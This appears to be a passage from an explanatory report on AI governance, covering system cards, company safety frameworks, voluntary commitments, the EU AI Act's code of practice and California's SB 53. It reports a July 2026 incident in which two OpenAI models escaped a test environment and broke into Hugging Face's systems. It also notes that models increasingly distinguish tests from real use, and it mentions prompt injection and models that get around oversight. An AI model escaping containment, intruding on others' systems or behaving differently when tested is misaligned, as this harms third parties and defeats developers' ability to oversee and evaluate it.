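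Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, is a current example. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card in the order of its sections:

- **Section 1** summarises how Anthropic trained the model.
- **Section 2** reports the tests that Anthropic's safety framework calls for, including tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons. It also includes findings from METR, an outside evaluation group, and an update on the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions.
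- **Section 3** covers the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- **Section 4** covers safeguards and how the model handles harmful requests.
- **Section 5** covers the risks when the model acts on a user's behalf. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page.

The card also assesses the model's welfare. Anthropic's June card for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered welfare in section 7, after a section on alignment that examined behaviour such as deceiving users or helping them with misuse. Section 8 gave the results of general ability tests.

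These cards have grown beyond the original one or two pages. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September card, says it is more than 200 pages long. A long card can still omit basic facts. Anthropic did not disclose the June models' parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

The company also controls the text after publication. Anthropic corrected mislabelled charts and a wrong test setting two days after releasing the June card, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for those models. Publishing the corrections is good practice, but no outside body had to approve the original or the changes.

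### How a safety framework works

A safety framework covers models that a company has yet to build, whereas a system card reports on an existing model. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Other companies use different names for theirs, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The company makes a conditional promise. It describes a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and tests whether new models have reached that threshold. If one has, the company must apply stronger safeguards or delay the model until it can.

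For example, OpenAI defined a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and monitoring of the model's tool use.

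OpenAI released Astra even though it judged that the model had reached a threshold the company calls critical. Reaching a threshold can therefore lead to more protection without stopping a release. OpenAI also wrote the threshold and decided which protections were enough.

There is some evidence that the frameworks affect what companies do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened safeguards on new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. But the frameworks depend on such tests, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in a later edition of the report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a company could miss a dangerous capability before release.

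Some of the people behind these policies wanted governments to make them compulsory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an international AI safety summit in November 2023 that the company's policy was a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* gave the conditional promises their usual name, "if-then commitments", and treated the voluntary versions as a step towards enforceable ones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to have such a policy.

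This is the opposite of the strategy in Maxwell and colleagues' model, where firms act voluntarily to prevent a law. But a company's commercial and safety motives for favouring regulation can be hard to separate, because a company that already has a framework would find a law based on it cheaper to follow than its competitors would.

### Promises to governments

Companies also made collective promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two most important sets.

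| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| First signed | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| Later signatories | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | Several others, including Magic and Nvidia |
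| Main document | A public report on a new model's abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | A safety framework |

The White House commitments covered eight subjects. Besides public reporting, companies promised to test their models by attacking them, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, study risks to society, and work on major social problems. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

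At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would keep risk below that point. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12 by Bengio and colleagues' count, and the deadline probably explains some of that growth.

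Neither set of promises included a penalty for breaking them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, separately made a similar pledge to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, according to Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results.

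### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question and agreed about 76% of the time. The full team then settled the disagreements.

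The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The study's summary gives an average of 17% for this commitment, counting Palantir as 0%, while its results table counts Palantir as 100% and gives 23%. The next lowest average was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%.

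The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce either and got full marks automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

Companies were also selective about what they reported. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps sell the models, and 15 named unsuitable uses, but only five reported safety evaluations. Public reporting was one of the commitments, so a company that published no safety evaluation had failed to do part of what it promised.

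A low score on the other commitments is harder to interpret because companies had not promised to publish evidence about them and have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The study may therefore understate how well companies protected their models. It may also overstate how well they met vague commitments. For example, Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

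The study also can't establish whether the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, whereas King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members. The six signatories in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten signatories averaged 41%. The Forum's members included several of the largest developers, which may have had more safety staff and published more before they signed.

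### What did the safety frameworks promise?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the text of 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, and based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm promises more credit than phrases such as "may consider".

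Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk. Independent oversight was also weak. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven companies said nothing about internal audit.

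These scores measure the frameworks against an ambitious standard, drawn from industries that took decades to develop their practices. The scores also do not measure conduct, since a company could do more or less than its framework says.

A company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 companies had already published on each criterion. This is strong evidence that most companies could have written better frameworks without devising new provisions, though following them all would be harder than writing them down.

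The exact rankings deserve less weight. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. AI Lab Watch counted other evidence besides the frameworks, so the two assessments partly measured different things.

Companies could also weaken their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some revised frameworks were less specific than earlier versions, without a clear justification. Several companies judged their risks relative to their competitors' risks. If one company lowered its standards, others could use that as a reason to lower theirs.

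### Late and missing documents

Stelling and colleagues name six companies that promised a safety framework but had not produced one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. It published a card the following month. A draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, released in August, omitted those thresholds.

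Other companies said that a particular release did not need a report, or did not need one yet. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that it had not published the card at first because the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced).

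OpenAI's reason is plausible, since a minor release may add little risk. Google's is weaker, because people could already use the model and an experimental product can still cause harm. Each company decided which releases its commitment covered, and outsiders could not overrule it because the commitment was voluntary.

### What could a legislator copy by 2025?

By 2025 the main documents were similar enough in outline for legislators to borrow. A legislator could require a report on each major model covering its abilities, intended uses and safety tests, and point to leading companies that already published one. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks also usually covered the same topics: evaluations, capability thresholds, security measures and responses to danger. Most addressed between two and four kinds of catastrophic risk, usually from a list of chemical, biological, radiological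 and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

Companies agreed much less about what belonged under those headings. They differed on how dangerous a capability had to be to cross a threshold, which safeguards should follow, and who could stop a release. They had no shared rule for which models needed a report or when it was due. Many also withheld the kinds of technical details that the EU's Model Documentation Form later covered.

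California's legislators borrowed only the outline of the companies' documentation for SB 53. None of the 12 companies had come close to defining a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so a legislator who wanted one would have had to write it from scratch.

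## How did company documents shape the EU code of practice?

In November 2023, with the AI Act nearly finished, the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected to the rules other negotiators wanted for the large models behind chatbots. In an informal paper, they opposed "un-tested norms" and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for now. They also wanted developers to be required to produce model cards, and said European standards could come later.

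Neither of the EU's two legislative bodies had asked for a code. The Council wanted to extend the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, while the European Parliament wanted separate legal duties for the models. Negotiators added codes of practice to the Act during the final, private negotiations. In his account of the code, Alexander Peukert, a law professor who later co-chaired the working group on transparency and copyright, traces the idea to the three governments' paper. The timing and wording fit his explanation, but no public record of the negotiations confirms it.

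### What the legislators did with the proposal

The three governments got a code and compulsory documentation, but not self-regulation. Under Article 53 of the Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply whether or not a provider signs a code of practice. Article 56 covers such codes, which explain how a provider can meet the duties.

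Two annexes list what the documentation must contain. Annex XI covers what a provider must be able to show the authorities, with a second part on testing that applies only to models with systemic risk. Annex XII is a shorter list of what the provider must give companies that build on the model. Neither annex contains the term "model card", but it appears in the Act's preamble, where legislators encouraged developers of free and open-source tools to use "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets".

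### Thirteen drafters

The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to lead the working groups and write the code. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on September 30, 2024. The experts published drafts in November, December and March. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The final code came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

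European standards committees work by consensus, but these experts could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and Peukert writes that they sometimes did. Their freedom was limited because the AI Office advised them throughout and later had to judge whether the code was adequate, and because a code that no large developer would sign would have achieved little. National governments had little influence on the text because most were not ready to contribute at the speed the AI Office set, although three of them had probably suggested the idea.

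Developers had better access to the experts than other participants did. They had their own workshops with the chairs, while campaign groups and academics mostly met the chairs in four large online sessions where few people could speak, though anyone could ask for a separate meeting. Peukert defends the arrangement, arguing that the rules bind only developers, that developers know the technology best, and that Article 56 gives them a larger role than other groups.

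Peukert helped run the process and so has an interest in defending it, but also criticizes it. Nobody controlled all three steps of drafting, signing and approving the code, so it is hard to say who is accountable for it. The chairs agreed not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission, so outsiders will struggle to find out who asked for which change, and the best public evidence is the drafts.

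### Model cards and the Model Documentation Form

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter applies to most general-purpose models, with an exception for some free and open-source ones. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which collects the information listed in Annex XII and the first part of Annex XI. The table compares the nine sections of the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed with the closest requirements in the Act.

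| Section of the 2018 model card | Closest requirement in the Act |
|---|---|
| Basic details | Release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence |
| Intended use | Intended tasks and acceptable use policy |
| Factors that affect performance | No separate item |
| Metrics | Evaluation metrics, for models with systemic risk |
| Evaluation data | Information on testing and validation data |
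| Training data | Type, origin and selection of the data |
| Test results | Evaluation results, for models with systemic risk |
| Ethical considerations | Methods for detecting bias in the data |
| Caveats | Information that helps other companies understand the model's limits |

The legislators kept most of the descriptive parts of a model card but dropped the detail about test results for ordinary models. Article 53 requires in general terms that the documentation include the results of the model's evaluation, but Annex XI specifies what to include only for models with systemic risk. The annex does not list test results for different groups of people, even for those models.

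They also added facts that companies often kept to themselves, such as the computing power and energy used to train the model. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), requires a signatory to answer another company's request for necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The signatory must also keep old versions of the documentation for 10 years after placing the model on the market.

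The largest change is in who can read the documentation. Researchers designed model cards for publication, but signatories give their documentation to the AI Office on request and part of it to companies that build on their models. The drafters only encouraged signatories to consider publishing it. A company could therefore comply fully while publishing less than a good model card contains.

Some transparency rules became weaker during drafting. The third draft required a single document containing everything in the form, but the final version lets signatories record the information however they like. The 10-year period originally began when the company withdrew the model, which could be years later. The second draft required providers to document the whole testing process and its outcomes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published second draft of the General-Purpose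 AI Code of Practice*. The final code commits only providers of models with systemic risk to keeping detailed records of testing.

Other changes, by contrast, made the code stricter for companies. The 14-day limit replaced a promise to act "in a timely manner". The third draft let the AI Office request only information "strictly necessary" for its work, but the drafters later deleted "strictly".

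There is good evidence that legislators had model cards in mind, since the three governments named them and the Act's preamble mentions them. It is less clear that they copied the cards' contents. EU product law has long required manufacturers to keep a technical file for inspectors, and a confidential record that officials can request is closer to that file than to a public model card.

### Safety frameworks

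The evidence of borrowing is much stronger for safety frameworks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires signatories whose models carry systemic risk to write a Safety and Security Framework. This framework has the same conditional structure as the companies' own policies. A signatory defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, states the safeguards each tier requires, and proceeds with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

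The code requires signatories to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Company frameworks usually drew on the same list. This overlap alone is weak evidence that they shaped the code, because companies and drafters could have taken the list from the same research. But the third draft also directed signatories to take account of other published frameworks, and it cited the Seoul commitments as a reason for one of its measures.

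Companies also influence what the code will require in future, because many of its commitments refer to best practice or the state of the art. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. The SEC's 1941 rule for auditors took the same approach.

The drafters limited how far industry practice can set the standard by requiring a framework to be state of the art, which they define as going beyond best practice. A signatory therefore cannot defend a poor framework by pointing out that its competitors' are equally poor. The effect of this limit will depend on whether the AI Office is willing to tell a company that the whole industry has fallen behind.

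The additions closely match the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' frameworks, particularly on unidentified risks and senior responsibility. Signatories must follow a structured process to find risks beyond the four compulsory ones, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. To meet the rule on responsibilities, a company can, among other things, assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

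Signatories must also estimate, with a margin for error, when they will build a model that reaches a higher tier of risk. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it, and review at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate and whether they followed it.

Some of the code's new material came from outside AI companies. Its basic sequence of identifying a risk, analysing it, deciding whether it is acceptable and then reducing it is standard in risk management. In the third draft, a signatory could meet the rule on responsibilities by following ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, or guidance from NIST or the internal auditors' profession. The final version no longer names those texts, but it divides responsibilities in much the same way.

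The drafters left the central decision to the companies, so each signatory still defines its own risk tiers and justifies what it considers acceptable. The second draft would have put every company's tiers on a fixed, comparable scale, but the drafters removed that scale because it conflicted with the flexibility they had given companies elsewhere. The third draft still required at least one tier at which the company would consider the risk unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. The final code requires only one tier that the company's model has not yet reached.

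Companies soon had a template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from August. It draws mainly on the code and secondarily on features that company policies share. METR (2025) also based a later version, from November, on California's new law. A developer can now write one framework for both the EU and California, which makes it harder to tell voluntary practice from drafting for legal compliance.

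### System cards and the Model Report

A company publishes a system card but sends the code's Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office. Both documents describe the model, its safety tests, its safeguards and the findings of outside testers. In the Model Report, the company must also explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what margin for error it allowed and what would change its conclusion.

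The company must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. It must outline the model's architecture and training data, which Anthropic left out of its June 2026 system card. It must also provide the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user types anything) and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

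The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the EU market. The company can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company submits an interim report with its main justification for releasing the model. Under the code, Google could have taken about as long to submit a full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro as it took to produce the late model card, but it would first have had to explain why the model was safe enough to release.

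The public may see very little of this documentation. A signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out commercially sensitive information. The code gives officials more than a typical system card contains, but a company could stop publishing system cards and still comply, unless another law required them.

The final code also drops some of what the third draft required in the report. Under that draft, larger companies had to explain why each test was state of the art and how they knew the results were valid and reproducible. Tests must still meet those standards, but a company can keep its reasons for choosing a method on file until the AI Office asks for them.

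The report resembles system cards, but there is little other evidence that the drafters modelled it on them. The final chapter never uses the term "system card", and the Act already required much of the information about testing. One item clearly comes from company practice. A signatory must state the principles its model should follow and how the model should rank conflicting instructions, in a document that the drafters say is "often known as a 'model specification'". OpenAI already published a document called the Model Spec.

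### Did American companies dilute the code?

Critics accused the largest developers, most of them American, of using their access to the drafters to weaken the code. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns more generally that giving providers so much discretion and industry such a large role in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI systems that act with little human supervision.

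The third draft contains some of the best evidence for the charge, because the drafters explained their changes in it. They removed a requirement for companies to assess whether they had followed their own frameworks. Providers "in particular" had complained that it would create too much paperwork. The drafters also dropped the key performance indicators, which specifically measured whether a company had kept each commitment. They said the indicators for monitoring after release were inflexible and easy to game.

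The final code does not fit the charge so neatly, as the table shows.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Fixed scale, comparable between companies | Each company's own, with one unacceptable tier | Each company's own, with one tier not yet reached |
| Performance indicators | Included | Removed | None |
| Security | Specific measures | A named security level or its equivalent | The company's own goal, with listed measures or alternatives |
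| Checking past compliance with the framework | Required | Removed | Required at least once a year |
| Updating the Model Report | Apparently every six months | After a material change | After a material change, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Keeping records of serious incidents | 12 months | 36 months | At least five years |

The security rules are hard to classify as weaker or stronger. The third draft required protection at SL3, a level on a scale from the research institute RAND, and told companies to follow standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the NIST requirements for defence suppliers. Samwald and colleagues removed those references and let each company set its own security goal, but the goal must include protection against attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

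The drafts are good evidence that providers influenced the code, but weak evidence about American companies in particular, because the drafters seldom said who had asked for a change and never gave nationalities. The drafters also restored two of the requirements they had removed, which suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted. Leading members of the European Parliament, who had reason to protect the Act they had negotiated, called the result a compromise that "retains core protections" despite "intense lobbying".

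The companies' main success was probably keeping the right to define acceptable risk. The definition affects whether a dangerous model reaches the market more than the frequency of reports does. However, the companies' frameworks offered no measurable limit to copy, so some of this freedom may reflect a lack of agreed science more than lobbying.

### What a signature is worth

Signing the code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard, which carries a presumption of conformity with the Act. The AI Office can still find that a company following the code has broken the Act. Legislators meant codes to fill the gap until a harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models exists, and the Commission had not requested one when Peukert wrote.

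A company that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies with the law by other adequate means. It must explain and defend its own methods, whereas officials will mostly check whether a signatory has kept its commitments. The Commission has said that non-signatories may also receive more requests for information. A signatory that breaks the law may get a smaller fine, because the Commission can take its commitments into account.

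The Commission could make the code harder to avoid by giving it "general validity" through a formal decision. The Act does not specify exactly what that would change. Peukert thinks the code would then be the only way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. For that reason, Peukert thinks the Commission should use the power only if nobody has found an adequate alternative.

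The code had no legal effect when the experts finished it. On August 1, 2025, the day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the AI Office and a board of national representatives published their assessments that the code was adequate. Peukert argues that this step made the code part of EU law. The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about harmonised standards in the dispute over crushed stone in Dublin, but it is unclear whether the Court would treat the code the same way.

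### Who signed, and who refused

Twenty-six companies signed the code at the start, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, many of them small European firms. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not among them. Signing could require new work from Mistral AI, which had promised a safety framework at Seoul but had not produced one when Stelling and colleagues checked. It now needs one for any model that carries systemic risk.

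Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond what the Act required. The complaint about scope has some basis, because the drafters turned a few general duties in the Act into dozens of pages of specific measures. But those duties still apply to Meta, and it now has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which arguably leaves it in a less certain position than a signatory.

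Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It must therefore prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The Act lets providers of ordinary models sign only the parts on documentation and copyright. It does not mention xAI's choice, but the Commission accepted it. Peukert concludes that there are in practice three codes and that a company can choose among them.

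The signatories have set up a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. This gives them regular contact with the officials who supervise them, which Meta and other companies that did not sign may lack.

### A compulsory form for training data

The AI Office itself wrote the template for the summary of training data, although Article 56 lists the summary among the subjects that a code should cover. The office presented its early ideas to the participants once and let them comment in writing. Every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that refused to sign the code, must fill in the template and publish the result.

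Many large developers published very little about their training data, which they had a strong interest in keeping secret. The AI Office therefore had little company practice to borrow, and officials wrote a compulsory public form themselves. Where companies already had a usable document, officials let them help turn it into an optional code. This is only one example, but it suggests that regulators can manage without an industry text when legislators have already decided that the public should have the information.

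### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, request access to models, evaluate them and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people to check the most advanced models of several large companies. Just before the deadline, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety work fitted the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

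An incident that July had already raised doubts about the reporting rules. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It is unclear whether OpenAI had also informed the AI Office privately.

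On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In December, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* described them as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. The AI Office expected providers to have already prepared their documentation and to have either signed the code or met the requirements of its three chapters in another way. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55.

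Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the authorities, so it has firsthand experience of the process but also sells help with it. If the description is right, the AI Office is using the code as a checklist even for companies that did not sign it. That would make the code more binding in practice than its legal status suggests, because a company with its own methods would have to explain them chapter by chapter.

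The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. These channels could matter more than the requests because a small unit cannot inspect every model closely and may depend on insiders, as the US government did in the MORSECORP case.

Officials have also begun to interpret the code much as lawyers interpret a statute. On October 28, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on Commitment 8, which deals with who in a company is responsible for risk. The report examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rules. It then compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist. Officials may now expect a company that signed a page of general language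 about responsibilities to meet every item on that list.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

The AI Office drafted a second code, on marking AI-generated content, in much the same way. The code concerns Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, sound or video must add marks to the output that software can detect. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) must tell their audience that AI made them.

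The first list of signatories reportedly had more than 180 organisations, about seven times as many as initially signed the code for general-purpose models. Marking content is a much smaller commitment than giving officials a model's safety tests, and the duties cover far more organisations. Many large developers had also already committed to labelling as part of their White House commitments. OpenAI, one of the signatories, already used Content Credentials, which attach a record of a file's origin, and SynthID, a hidden watermark.

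Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks. Organisations that only use AI got no extra time to comply with their duty to disclose deepfakes.

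## What have American states and other governments written into law?

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. A year later he signed SB 53, written by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish documents similar to those the leading developers were already publishing.

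### The vetoed bill and its replacement

SB 1047 would have covered more kinds of business than the state laws that followed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for the most advanced models by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the bill would have placed duties on developers, operators of the computing clusters they train on, and auditors. The bill's shutdown requirement, one of its most disputed parts, would have extended to copies and lightly modified versions of a model. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

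Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. That reason is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Strong industry opposition to the first bill probably does more to explain why he vetoed it but signed SB 53.

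After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and independent risk assessment. Legislators cited the report in SB 53 and made the first two compulsory, but not independent assessment.

### What SB 53 requires

In finding (l) of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), legislators called published safety frameworks "an industry best practice" and demanded "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act does much more to make reporting mandatory than to make it standardized or objective. Each company still chooses its own tests and thresholds, so readers will struggle to compare companies' reports.

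The act applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That number comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, so the state borrowed from federal policy as well as from companies. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed the threshold by May 2026. The threshold is becoming outdated as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

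A large developer must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

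1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing for them
3. applying safeguards based on the test results
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
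8. identifying and responding to serious safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

Companies' voluntary frameworks already covered much of this, though they were weak on third parties and internal governance. But a company only has to describe its approach, so one that seldom hires outside assessors could probably comply by disclosing that.

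The act similarly draws on model cards and system cards. By the time a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with seven basic facts, including the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card or model card.

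The required summaries could fit on a few pages. Under the act, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures. A company that now publishes a long system card could therefore cut most of it without violating the act.

### Weakening a framework and publishing a reason

The strongest provision in SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework. This makes the company's voluntary promises legally enforceable, but the company can still amend the framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

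Suppose a developer promises in its framework that if a model crosses a threshold for help with biological weapons, the company will release it only after an outside team has tried to defeat the safeguards. In early March a new model crosses the threshold. No outside team is free until May, and a competitor has just released a similar model.

If the developer releases the model anyway, it has failed to comply with its framework, and the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. If it also tells the public that it followed the framework, it has probably also violated the act's ban on misleading statements.

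Suppose that on March 10 the developer changes the framework to let its own staff do the testing, and releases the model the next day. It has until April 9 to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It doesn't need anyone's permission, and the act sets no standard for the reasons, so it would apparently be enough to say that a competitor released a similar model without outside testing.

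The developer could not hide the change for long, because its transparency report, due by the day of release, must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. Its justification for the change must not mislead either, so the attorney general would have a case if managers dropped the test to catch up with a competitor but told the public that in-house testing was safer. The act also protects employees responsible for handling safety risks if they report such a violation. The developer takes some legal risk if it releases the model before publishing the change, because the act does not make clear whether an unpublished amendment counts.

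The main consequence for a company that weakens its framework is therefore embarrassment. This is still an improvement on the voluntary period, when companies could weaken a framework without explanation, because journalists, customers and legislators now get a dated document that they can challenge.

As under deception law, a vague promise is safer for a developer than a precise one, because a developer that commits only to "consider" outside testing can hardly break that commitment. Legislators limited this problem by requiring a framework that covers all ten topics, so a company cannot avoid making commitments by having no policy. But they did not require the framework to be specific.

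California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the framework duty covers. The EU could fine the same company up to $15 million. Repeated violations in California could cost a company more than $1 million, but only the attorney general can bring a case.

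### New York copies California

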